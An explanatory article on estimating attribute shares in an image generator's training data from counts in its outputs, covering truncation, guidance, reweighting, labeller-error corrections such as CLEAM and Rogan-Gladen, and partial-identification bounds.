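# Auditing an image generator's training data by counting attributes in its outputs

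## What is counted, and what it is meant to reveal

An image generator learns from a large collection of pictures and then produces new pictures of the same kind. Its developer often keeps the collection private, but outsiders can still learn something about it by generating many images, counting how often a visible property occurs, and using that frequency to estimate how often the property occurs in the training pictures.

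An auditor can run a face generator as often as she likes but has never seen its training photographs. She generates 10,000 faces and finds eyeglasses on 1,800. She wants to conclude that about 18% of the training photographs also show eyeglasses. Eyeglasses are an attribute, a property of an image that somebody can label, and 18% is a share, the fraction of a set of images that has the attribute. Eyeglasses are easy to count because most faces clearly have them or don't. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found few borderline images for eyeglasses, whereas "young" and "big nose" vary gradually, so their counts depend on where the labeller sets the cutoff.

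In *Analyzing Demographic Bias in Artificially Generated Facial Pictures* (2020), Salminen, Jung and colleagues generated 10,000 faces and found them skewed towards young people, especially white women. Whether this result indicates the same skew in the training photographs depends on how the generator works, which settings the auditors chose and how they labelled the images.

### From random numbers to pictures

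Most of the evidence on this kind of audit comes from two families of generator. The older is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real training images mixed with generated ones and assigns each a probability of being real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving in response to the other.

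The list of random numbers is called the latent code. In StyleGAN, a face generator described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), it has 512 entries. Each code determines a face, except for fine details such as the placement of individual hairs, which depend on extra random numbers. No single entry has to correspond to eyeglasses, but some regions in the space of possible codes produce faces with eyeglasses, and the chance that a random code lands in one of those regions is the chance that the next face will have them. Karras and colleagues point out that these chances have to match the frequencies in the training data. In their example, the training set has no long-haired men, so a generator that fits it must have no codes that produce long-haired men.

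The auditor relies on this matching. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the generator does best only when its images have the same distribution as the data. The discriminator can then only give every picture a probability of one half. Real networks have limited capacity, and Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that the generator can fail by turning too many different codes into the same image.

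A diffusion model turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) obtained high-quality images this way in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes the method as a fixed process and a learned one. The fixed process adds random noise to a training picture step by step until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo those steps. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. The starting noise serves as the latent code, but the original procedure also adds a little fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise alone does not determine what the picture will show.

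Training in both families rewards resemblance to the pictures as a whole, so a correct share of eyeglasses is a by-product, not a specific target. *The Steering Budget* (2026) describes a generator of crystal structures that matches its training data on density but not on stability. It matches on density because density follows directly from the shape of the crystal, but small errors in the structure change the energy on which stability depends. A generator's success with one attribute is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

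### Prompts, truncation and guidance

An unconditional generator takes only a latent code, and its images should represent the whole training collection. A conditional generator also takes an instruction, either a class label or, in text-to-image models, a written prompt. If the auditor asks for "a portrait of a librarian" and counts eyeglasses, she learns how often the model draws librarians with eyeglasses. She can compare that share with the share in the training pictures of librarians, if she can decide which those are, but she can't use it to estimate how common eyeglasses are in the whole collection.

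Users also have settings that improve image quality by reducing variety, and these can change the count without any change to the model. In GANs the usual setting is truncation, which moves every latent code part of the way towards the average code (StyleGAN does this with an intermediate version of the code). Karras and colleagues note that generators learn rare kinds of picture poorly because they have few examples. Truncation avoids these kinds, so the faces look better but more alike. If the user moves the codes all the way to the average, every image shows roughly the same face, a sort of average of the collection. When Karras and colleagues moved codes past the average to the opposite side, glasses, age, hair length and often gender flipped. Truncation can therefore be expected to change how often attributes such as eyeglasses appear.

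Pries, Bhulai and van der Mei (2022), in *Evaluating a face generator from a human perspective*, measured the effect of truncation on StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, using 100,000 images with truncation and 100,000 without. An automatic classifier gave "white" as the most likely label for 57.8% of the training faces, 57.2% of the untruncated faces, and 77.7% of the faces whose codes had been moved halfway to the average. Truncation can also make a small group disappear from the outputs. When Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) applied the same degree of truncation in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, the proportion of generated faces that annotators labelled as Black fell from 4% to 0%. An auditor who works from a ready-made gallery of generated faces needs to know whether somebody truncated them, and may have no way to find out.

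Guidance has a similar effect in diffusion models that take a label or a prompt. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used a separate image classifier to push each denoising step towards pictures to which the classifier assigns a high probability of belonging to the requested class. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removed the need for a classifier. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the label and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. Both methods produce clearer examples of the class and fewer unusual ones.

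A little guidance can bring generated images closer to real ones than no guidance does, so telling auditors to switch it off would be too simple. Ho and Salimans used the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones (lower is closer). On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, the distance was about 7.2 without guidance, 2.4 with a little and 21.5 with a lot. But a low distance does not guarantee correct shares. Zhang and colleagues found that the distance and the accuracy of the shares do not consistently improve together during training, and they studied unconditional models so that guidance could not affect their results. Ho and Salimans also caution that the variety lost through guidance may do harm where part of the data is already underrepresented.

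### Four different shares

So far, "share" has referred to several quantities, and much confusion in this area comes from mixing them up. The training share is the fraction of the model's training images that have a given attribute. The output share is the true fraction among images the generator produces under stated settings. The measured share is a labeller's uncorrected estimate of the output share. The labeller may be a person or an attribute classifier, a model that labels images as having or lacking an attribute, and both make mistakes. A reference share is the attribute's share in some real population or the share that somebody thinks ideal.

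Suppose that the developer of the face generator later opens the files to the auditor. The numbers are invented.

| Share of faces with eyeglasses | Value | Source of the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: adults in the auditor's country | 45% | |
| Training | 20% | Which photographs the developer collected |
| Output | 19% | What the generator learned, and the sampling settings |
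| Measured | 18% | Rimless frames that the labeller missed |

This generator's output share is within one percentage point of the share in its training data. It is 26 points below the population share, and 25 of those points were already missing from the training data. Before the training files were open, the auditor had only the 18% she counted in the outputs. A different generator, with a training share of 45% and heavy truncation, could have produced the same figure. Chance is a smaller concern at this sample size, since a repeat with 10,000 fresh codes would usually land within about a point of her first count.

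FFHQ, a widely used face dataset, is a real example of the same pattern. Maluleke and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 of its images and found 4% Black faces, which they judged too few relative to the global Black population. Without truncation, the generator trained on FFHQ stayed close to the dataset's composition, so it underrepresented Black people while faithfully reflecting its training data.

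Zhang and colleagues make this distinction in their definitions. They define a dataset's bias as the share of its images with an attribute minus an ideal share, and define a generator's bias in the same way. Subtracting the dataset's bias from the generator's cancels the ideal share and leaves the output share minus the training share. This difference is the attribute shift, and researchers can measure it without agreeing on how many faces ought to wear eyeglasses. In the invented example the shift is minus one point, though Zhang and colleagues report only its absolute size. Bias amplification is a shift that makes an existing imbalance larger.

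### The datasets and their labels

Four image collections recur in this research. FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) holds 70,000 sharp face photographs that Karras and colleagues gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr, "thus inheriting all the biases of that website", in their words. CelebA has more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each with forty yes-or-no labels for attributes such as eyeglasses. *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models* (2020) used a model to re-render FFHQ faces in the style of CelebA and its high-quality version, CelebA-HQ, and the faces gained make-up, lost wrinkles and covered a narrower range of ages. FairFace excludes public figures and labels its 108,501 photographs by age, gender and seven categories of race. LAION-5B is a vast set of captioned web images used to train the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. It has no attribute labels, so researchers must first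 search it for relevant pictures and label them.

Labels for race and gender record how a face looks to the person or program labelling it, not the person's identity. Maluleke and colleagues make this explicit by using the term "perceived race" throughout. When they asked crowd workers to label 1,000 FairFace images, the workers' labels matched the dataset's 76% of the time. Agreement was highest for distinguishing Black faces from white ones, so the team focused on those two groups. Zhang and colleagues observe similar problems in CelebA, which sorts everyone into two genders and has an "attractive" label that reflects the taste of a particular time and place.

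A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so an auditor can record only its perceived attributes. For a fair comparison, the auditor also needs perceived labels for the training photographs, preferably from the same labeller, because results can differ between labellers. Crowd workers labelled 69% of their FFHQ sample as white, while Pries and colleagues obtained 57.8% from their classifier. The workers chose between Black, white, neither and "cannot determine", while the classifier had six racial categories, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The software that Pries and colleagues used also failed to detect a face in roughly a tenth of the FFHQ images and left those out. They suspected that eyewear was one of the causes, in which case the omissions could skew a count of eyeglasses.

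### Who would run such an audit

Outside researchers are the obvious users of this method. In Cybernetic Forests' *This Black Woman Does Not Exist*, the writer suspected that a skew in generated faces came from the training set and went through four folders of FFHQ, 4,000 pictures, to count how many showed Black women. FFHQ is public, so the writer could download the pictures and count them directly. With most commercial generators, outsiders can see neither the model's weights nor its training data, which is the situation *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) describes. That work tries to establish whether particular pictures were in the training set, while counting attributes in outputs is meant to show only how common a type of picture was.

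Some developers of face recognition now train on synthetic faces, because photographs of real people raise ethical and legal difficulties. Huber (2024), in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic Based Face Recognition*, compared the distribution of gender, ethnicity, age and head position in synthetic and authentic sets, and examined how the generator's training data affect the synthetic distribution. For a developer buying a generator for this purpose, an attribute's share of the outputs arguably matters more than its share of the training data, since the recognition system will learn from the outputs. Knowing the training share helps explain why an attribute is scarce in the outputs.

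Developers who inherit a model from another team or download a released one face a similar question, but have more power to act on the answer. Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, examined a released StyleGAN2 for eyeglasses, age, gender and race, then chose latent codes to balance its outputs. They designed the method to work without the original training data, which they note end-users often cannot obtain. If a shortage of eyeglasses comes from truncation, the developer can change the truncation setting. If it comes from the training photographs, she can rebalance the sampling as Tan and colleagues did, or collect more photographs and retrain the model.

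## The argument from outputs to training data

The auditor who counted eyeglasses on 18% of her 10,000 generated faces still has no figure for the training photographs. To get one from her count she needs four premises:

1. The labels are right, so the measured share equals the output share.
2. The samples come from the model's own distribution, which truncation, guidance or a rewritten prompt would distort.
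3. The model reproduces the attribute's training share.
4. Every training image counted equally during training.

If all four premises hold, her estimate is 18%, subject to sampling error. Any of them can fail without her being able to tell from the count. She can check the labeller against pictures whose labels she knows, and she can often change the sampling settings, but the last two premises concern a training run she did not observe.

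### From training share to measured share

Let t be the training share of eyeglasses, and suppose that training gives each picture with eyeglasses w times the weight of any other picture. The model then learns as if the share were

e = wt / (wt + 1 − t).

With equal weights, w is 1 and e equals t. The trained generator produces eyeglasses at some rate g = F(e), where F covers whatever the network gets wrong about the attribute. The sampling settings turn g into the output share, o = S(g). Finally, the labeller reports eyeglasses on a fraction s of the faces that have them and on a fraction f of the faces that don't, so the measured share is

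m = so + f(1 − o).

Each premise amounts to the claim that one of these four functions returns its input unchanged. The auditor has m and wants t, so she must run the chain backwards, starting with the labeller and ending with the weights. (Writing F and S as functions of a single share is a simplification. The effect of truncation on eyeglasses also depends on where the codes for such faces lie.)

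Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, address the same problem for text by estimating what proportions of web pages, code, books and other material a language model learned from, using only text it generates. They distinguish the true training mixture from a "latent effective prior", the mixture that the model's behaviour reflects. This is roughly the distinction between t and g. Their method corrects for the labeller's errors and then treats the effective prior as an estimate of the training mixture. For a version of LLaMA-1, a language model with a published training recipe, the estimated and documented mixtures overlapped by 95%.

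The choice of prompt mattered far more than the correction. On another open model, OLMo-1B, the overlap was 94% with neutral prompts and 23% with prompts that asked for expository writing, while leaving out the correction lowered it by less than two points. The overlap can also be high despite large errors in small categories. For OLMo-3 it was 86%, but the method estimated that books made up 3.4% of the training data and Wikipedia 8.3%, when the documented figures were 12.6% and 0.04%. Errors of this kind matter in an audit for a minority attribute. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a related method that computes training proportions from generated ones, and notes that the reconstruction is approximate and depends on assumed conditions.

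In image generators, guidance strength raises a problem similar to the prompt problem. According to *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), demographic shares can change with guidance strength, and a fix that works at one strength may not work at another. An auditor therefore needs to know S for the exact setting she used.

### Datasets that the outputs cannot tell apart

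Suppose 10% of a developer's photographs show eyeglasses and training gives those photographs double weight. The formula gives e = 0.2 / 1.1, or 18.2%. A second developer has a similar collection, except that 18.2% of the photographs show eyeglasses, and weights them all equally. If both generators are perfect, both put eyeglasses on 18.2% of their faces. Generating a million images from each would only give the auditor a more precise estimate of that 18.2%.

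A common training objective adds up each image's loss multiplied by its weight, so an image with weight two contributes exactly as much as two copies with weight one. Training on 100 photographs, ten of them at double weight, therefore minimises the same sum as training on 110 files in which those ten appear twice. The two runs can produce the same network, so even someone with full access to the model couldn't tell which dataset produced it.

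Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) deliberately weighted training pictures unequally in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. They trained a GAN on two subsets of CelebA, one 90% female and one balanced. A classifier estimated how typical each picture in the skewed subset was of the balanced subset, and the more typical pictures got more weight. Among 100 faces from the resulting generator, a gender classifier counted 52 women and 48 men. They varied the size of the balanced subset from a tenth of the skewed one to the same size, so the combined training data was between 70% and 86% female. An auditor who assumed equal weights would have underestimated the female share by 18 to 34 percentage points, even with a faultless labeller.

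Labelling can create the same ambiguity when two categories look alike. C4, a text collection, is a filtered part of the larger web archive Common Crawl. When Luo and colleagues estimated the two separately for LLaMA-1, the overlap between their estimate and the documented mixture fell from 95% to 42%. Many different splits between C4 and Common Crawl would produce nearly the same generated text. Merging the two categories restored the accuracy, but the merged estimate doesn't show how much of the data came from each.

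### Duplicates, filters and fine-tuning

Developers can weight training images unequally without choosing to. The simplest cause is duplicate files. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2023) found in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* that about 700 million of that collection's two billion images, roughly a third, are duplicates.

If 180 of 1,000 files show eyeglasses, and 100 of those 180 are copies of a single publicity portrait, then eyeglasses appear in 18% of the files but in only 9% of the distinct pictures (81 out of 901). Which rate the model learns depends on whether the developer removed the copies before training. Heavy duplication sometimes shows in the outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely reproduced some pictures that recur many times in LAION, provided that their captions were also similar. Version 2.1,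 whose developers had de-duplicated the data, reproduced almost none of the same pictures. But an auditor who sees no copies in the outputs cannot infer that the training data had no duplicates.

If a developer discards pictures before training, they are not part of the training data, so the outputs can still be used to infer an attribute's share of that data, but not its share of what the developer originally collected. If a model first trains on everything and then continues on a selected subset, the selected pictures count again and so have more weight in the training share.

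The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a common tool for selecting pictures, scores them for visual appeal. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined about 1.2 billion images that the predictor had scored. Captions of the roughly 625,000 images with top scores were more likely than chance to mention women, and less likely to mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

An auditor who tests the scorer only on generated faces can get the direction of such a filter's effect wrong. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in face pictures while leaving the other pixels unchanged. On generated faces, the LAION scorer gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On real photographs, it scored lighter skin slightly higher, but this effect was 6.5 times smaller. The main effect on real photographs was that altering the skin in either direction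 lowered the score.

Later fine-tuning reweights the model's outputs further. *The Steering Budget* gives the standard formula for tuning a model towards a reward while penalising departures from the original model. Each picture's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(R/β), where R is the picture's reward and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. If the reward is 0.69β higher for pictures with eyeglasses than for otherwise similar pictures without them, the odds of eyeglasses double.

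In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers tuned a diffusion model trained on CelebA to score well on PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. They generated 1,000 faces from the same random seeds before and after tuning. Faces that a classifier had labelled non-white often became white after tuning, although the CelebA training photographs were the same. Rewards can also have this effect at generation time, without any change to the generator. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that when individual images were optimised against two widely used reward models, the people in them, who had varied in appearance, converged on looking white.

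### Fidelity depends on the property

Even with equal weights, the generator might not reproduce this particular attribute. *The Steering Budget* tested this for a crystal generator by grouping crystals by their chemistry, averaging a property within each group, and correlating the generator's averages with those of the training data. The correlation was 0.985 for density, 0.879 for how plausibly the atoms bond, and 0.488 for stability, though the uncertainty range for bonding was 0.04 to 0.97. A small pilot had predicted this ranking before the full measurement. For an image generator trained on ImageNet, the class averages followed the data closely on how much a picture resembled an animal, food or nature. They followed it less closely on brightness and visual appeal, which also needed more samples to measure well.

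A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the averages are correct, because a generator that raised every group's average by the same amount would still score a perfect 1. *The Steering Budget* therefore also measures drift and the spread ratio. Drift is the typical distance between a group's average in the outputs and its average in the training data. It is calculated by squaring each group's difference, dividing by the variance within the group, averaging over the groups and taking the square root. A drift of 0.5 means that the averages have typically moved by half of a group's own standard deviation. The spread ratio compares the variety within groups in the outputs with that in the data, and a value of 1 means that the generator has preserved it. The work sometimes defines this as a ratio of variances and sometimes as the square root of that ratio, so a value of 0.8 could mean that the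 outputs have lost either 20% or 36% of the variance.

For a yes-or-no attribute such as eyeglasses, the average is the share of images with the attribute, and the variance follows from that share, so the spread ratio adds no information. If the auditor treats the whole collection as one group, drift is the size of the attribute shift divided by the attribute's standard deviation. A fall from 20% to 19% gives a drift of 0.01 / 0.4, or 0.025.

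Both measures require the training data. *The Steering Budget* also tests an audit that doesn't. The auditor chooses a mix of groups, samples the generator under that mix and measures how much a property varies between groups. For crystals, the estimate was within 6% of the true value when the chosen mix overlapped the real one, but it failed badly when there was no overlap. This audit cannot reveal a group's unknown share of the training data, because the auditor sets the groups' shares.

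### What a bound can still say

When data can't determine a single answer, researchers can still use them to narrow the possible answers. Economists and statisticians call this approach partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates it with a survey of homeless people in which researchers can find only some of the original participants six months later. Without further assumptions, the data don't determine the average outcome for the whole group, but they limit it to a range.

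For the auditor, the calculation is easiest in odds. An output share of 18%, already corrected for labelling errors, means odds of 18 to 82. Reweighting multiplies the training odds by w, so she divides by w to recover them:

t = o / (o + w(1 − o)).

If she knows only that w lies between one half and two, the training share could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The range depends heavily on how large a factor she allows.

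| Largest factor allowed, in either direction | Training shares compatible with an 18% output share |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 18% |
| 1.5 | 12.8% to 24.8% |
| 2 | 9.9% to 30.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% to 39.7% |
| 5 | 4.2% to 52.3% |

Generating more images would barely narrow the range. With 10,000 images, chance widens the table's range for a factor of two only slightly, to between 9.4% and 31.6%, and an unlimited number would only remove that widening.

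These ranges account only for unequal weights. If the sampling settings and the generator's errors are also uncertain, their effects on the odds multiply with w, and three distortions of 1.26 each combine to make a factor of two. Some distortions are much larger, such as the truncation that Pries and colleagues measured, which multiplied the odds of a face being labelled white by about 2.6.

*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) uses a general version of this bound, due to Aronow and Lee. It allows each individual to have a different unknown weight, as long as the largest weight is at most some multiple of the smallest. For a yes-or-no attribute, it reduces to the calculation above, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that all pictures with eyeglasses carry the same weight.

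Miratrix and colleagues used the bound to estimate what the average score on a national mathematics test in Chile would have been if every Aymara student had taken it, based on the scores of 847 who did. The observed average was 502. When they allowed some students to be nine times as likely as others to appear in the sample, the estimate ranged from 410 to 591. Assuming that the whole group's scores were symmetrically distributed narrowed the range to 426 to 578. They note that plausible assumptions about shape are harder to find for yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor counting eyeglasses needs some other kind of outside knowledge.

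She might know the direction of a distortion. If she can establish that fine-tuning made eyeglasses rarer and that nothing else changed the weights, w is below 1 and the range shrinks to between 18% and 30.5%. She might also know part of the data. If a public collection makes up 80% of the training images and she finds eyeglasses in 15% of it, the training share must be at least 12%. Results from similar models can help her estimate the generator's own errors. Zhang and colleagues found average shifts below one percentage point for clear-cut attributes in a diffusion model trained on CelebA. A developer's statement about de-duplication would help her estimate the weights. The cap itself always has to come from information other than the output counts, because they can't show that a factor of two is large enough.

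### When the count is zero

Suppose the auditor looks for eyepatches and finds none in n images. If a share p of all outputs had eyepatches, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 images, she can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of outputs have eyepatches. If the labeller misses half of all eyepatches, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

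Even with a perfect generator, this does not rule out eyepatches in the training data. A rate of 0.03% is 21 photographs in a collection the size of FFHQ, and 600,000 in a collection of two billion.

Real generators do worst on rare attributes. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that both GANs and diffusion models tend to under-represent the sparse regions of their data, and *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem in diffusion models to a training loss that favours the majority. Truncation can then remove a rare attribute from the outputs entirely, as it did with Black faces in the test by Maluleke and colleagues. A cap on the odds factor doesn't help in such cases, because the factor is zero when the generator has dropped a kind of face altogether. A count of zero is then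 compatible with any training share the generator could have failed to learn. Raising the sample to a million images would lower the limit on the output share to 0.0003% but would not rule out any of those training shares.

A few hits are also weak evidence. A labeller that wrongly detects an eyepatch on one face in a thousand will report about ten eyepatches in 10,000 images that contain none.

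## Counting attributes and correcting the count

Before generating anything, an auditor has to fix the settings and write them down: the model version, the prompt if there is one, the truncation or guidance strength, the number of denoising steps, and how she draws the latent codes. To measure the share under the model's own distribution, she turns truncation off, draws every code at random, and keeps every image, however odd it looks. People or a classifier then label the images. She divides the number of images with the attribute by the total to get the measured share, then calculates an interval around it.

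### Sampling error

The interval allows for chance. If the true share is p and she labels n independent images, the standard error of her result is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. At a share of 50%, where the error is largest, 100 images give a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so the interval is plus or minus 9.8 percentage points. With 10,000 images, a hundred times as many, the interval is only ten times narrower, at plus or minus 0.98 points.

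Small samples can look more conclusive than they are. Choi and colleagues counted 52 women and 48 men among 100 faces from their reweighted generator. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, that count is compatible with any female share from about 42% to 62%.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, drew 30 batches of 400 images, calculated the attribute's share in each, and based the interval on the spread between batches. This gives nearly the same interval as pooling all 12,000 images, a little under one point either side for a share near 61%. But they drew the batches from a fixed pool of about 9,000 images, so some images must have been drawn more than once, which adds no information about the generator. The pool's size alone leaves an uncertainty of about one point.

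### Errors in the labels

Generating more images does nothing about labelling errors. The measured share is still m = so + f(1 − o), where o is the output share, s is the labeller's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. Subtracting f from both sides leaves m − f = o(s − f), and therefore

o = (m − f) / (s − f).

This is the correction that Teo and colleagues use in CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). It requires no retraining, only the classifier's accuracy on each of the two classes. In their main example, the generator is StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, and the attribute is gender. A ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, correctly classified 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men in a set of real photographs, so s is 0.947 and f is 0.017. It labelled 61.0% of the generated faces as women. The correction gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017), or 63.8%, and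 people who labelled the generated faces by hand got 64.2%.

A classifier that is right about 97% of the time undercounted women by three points because its two kinds of mistake did not cancel. Missing 5.3% of the women removes about 3.4 points from the count, while mistaking 1.7% of the men for women adds back only 0.6. The mistakes cancel only when the share of women missed, o(1 − s), equals the share wrongly added, f(1 − o). For a classifier equally accurate on both classes, this happens only when the true share is 50%. At any other share, its mistakes pull the measured share towards 50%, so an uncorrected audit can make a skewed generator look more balanced than it is. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, called this pull a "pinching effect" and found that it grew as classifiers got worse.

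Teo and colleagues repeated the StyleGAN2 measurement with other classifiers, including CLIP, a general model that matches images with text.

| Classifier | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Measured share of women | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
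| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| CLIP | 99.8% | 97.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% |

The measured shares span twelve percentage points, but every corrected share is within one point of the hand-labelled share of 64.2%. An auditor who had only the VGG-16 count would have called this generator nearly balanced.

### The hand-labelled test sets

To check the correction, Teo and colleagues needed generated images with known attributes. They collected about 9,000 images each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, another face generator trained on CelebA-HQ, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion using four gender-neutral prompts. Crowd workers labelled gender in all three sets and black hair in the two GAN sets. According to the supplement, four workers judged each image, with the option to mark it as unidentifiable, and the majority decided the label. All four agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of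 the Stable Diffusion images.

The published errors are relative to the true share, so the 4.98% reported for ResNet-18 is an error of 3.2 percentage points on a true share of 64.2%. Across both GANs, both attributes and the four classifiers trained for the task, the uncorrected relative errors ranged from 4.98% to 17.13%. After correction, the largest was 1.83%. For Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the labeller, the uncorrected errors ranged from 1.49% to 9.14% depending on the prompt, and the corrected errors were at most 1.77%.

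They also tested attributes that are harder to classify, by drawing photographs from CelebA in chosen proportions and treating the draws as a generator's output. For "young", their classifier was right on 74.9% of one class and 85.2% of the other. When the first class made up 90% of the photographs, the classifier measured its share as 69.0%, and the correction brought this to 90.5%. The correction can only estimate shares under CelebA's own definition of "young".

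Comparisons between two sets of images suffer less from labelling errors than single shares do. If the labeller has the same s and f on both sets, the false alarms cancel in the subtraction:

m₁ − m₂ = (s − f)(o₁ − o₂).

The measured difference then has the right sign but is too small: 0.93 times the true difference for the ResNet-18 and 0.72 times for the VGG-16. This affects any attribute shift measured by running one labeller over both the training photographs and the outputs.

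It also weakens an argument by Teo and colleagues. They doubt the improvements reported for some published methods of balancing generators because those improvements are smaller than the errors they found in the measured shares. But if the same classifier measured the generator before and after balancing, most of its error would have affected both counts alike. Their recheck of the reweighting method of Choi and colleagues shows this. For hair colour (black or not), the classifier put the larger class at 72.9% without reweighting and 71.6% with it, and the correction raised these to 80.3% and 78.5%. The measured levels had been about seven points too low, but the improvement was real, and the correction increased it from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

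### An older formula under two other names

Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give it as (measured prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Sensitivity is s and specificity is 1 − f, so this is exactly CLEAM's formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Teo and colleagues added the hand-labelled generated images and evidence that the errors are large enough to matter.

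A third version comes from machine learning. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the real rate. Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. It solves for the class shares that would produce January's labels. With two classes, this is again m = so + f(1 − o). The matrix form also works with three or more classes, and Teo and colleagues propose the same extension for attributes with several categories.

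Teo and colleagues tested black-box shift estimation against CLEAM and found it worse. On the StyleGAN2 example, it gave 62.1% and CLEAM gave 63.8%. They suggest the cause is its assumption of label shift, which means that the two sets of images differ only in their class shares and the pictures within each class follow the same distribution. This can't explain the gap, because the method uses the assumption only to conclude that the classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same, and CLEAM also relies on unchanged accuracy. With the same accuracies and the same count, both formulas give 63.8%.

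The gap more likely comes from how Teo and colleagues implemented Lipton and colleagues' method, so it is not evidence that one method is better than the other. According to the supplement, they computed the weights from Lipton and colleagues' method and then ran CLEAM's algorithm with those weights in place of the accuracies. But the weights are ratios of new class shares to old ones, so multiplying each by the old share already gives the final answer.

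### A rare attribute

Suppose that 4% of a generator's faces have some attribute and that the classifier is 95% accurate on both classes. It finds 95% of the 4%, which is 3.8% of all faces, and wrongly reports the attribute on 5% of the other 96%, which adds 4.8%. The measured share is 8.6%, more than double the true share, and most of the faces counted don't have the attribute.

If the 95% figures are exactly right, the correction recovers the true share: (0.086 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.04. But a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can make the corrected share far too low or too high. If the classifier's accuracy on generated faces without the attribute is really 97%, it will flag 6.7% of all the faces, and an auditor who corrects with 95% will get 1.9%. If the accuracy is really 93%, she will get 6.1%. At 99%, the classifier would flag less than 5%, and her corrected share would be slightly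 below zero.

Unless it arose by chance, a negative corrected rate means that the count or the assumed accuracies are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative rates from a check of whether language models recommended items that exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable if chance produced them but can hide a bad accuracy estimate. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible values as a possible sign that the validation data do not fit the population under study.

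### How uncertain accuracy widens the interval

CLEAM computes its interval by applying the correction to both ends of the ordinary sampling interval, treating the classifier's accuracy as known. For StyleGAN2, this gives 62.9% to 64.6%. Teo and colleagues published sixteen such intervals, one for each combination of two GANs, two attributes and four trained classifiers. Each is supposed to be a 95% interval, but only eleven contain the hand-labelled share. The sixteen intervals are not independent tests, because they come from the same two pools of images, but the result suggests that they are too narrow.

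Rogan and Gladen's original variance has two more terms for exactly this reason. If the accuracies come from a validation images with the attribute and b without it, the variance of the corrected share is

[ m(1 − m)/n + s(1 − s)o²/a + f(1 − f)(1 − o)²/b ] / (s − f)².

Only the first term shrinks as the auditor generates more images. For the 4% attribute, the third term dominates because nearly all faces lack it. The table applies the formula to that example, assuming 500 validation images with the attribute wherever the accuracy is an estimate.

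| Generated images | Validation images without the attribute | 95% interval around 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Accuracy known exactly | ± 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | ± 2.1 points |
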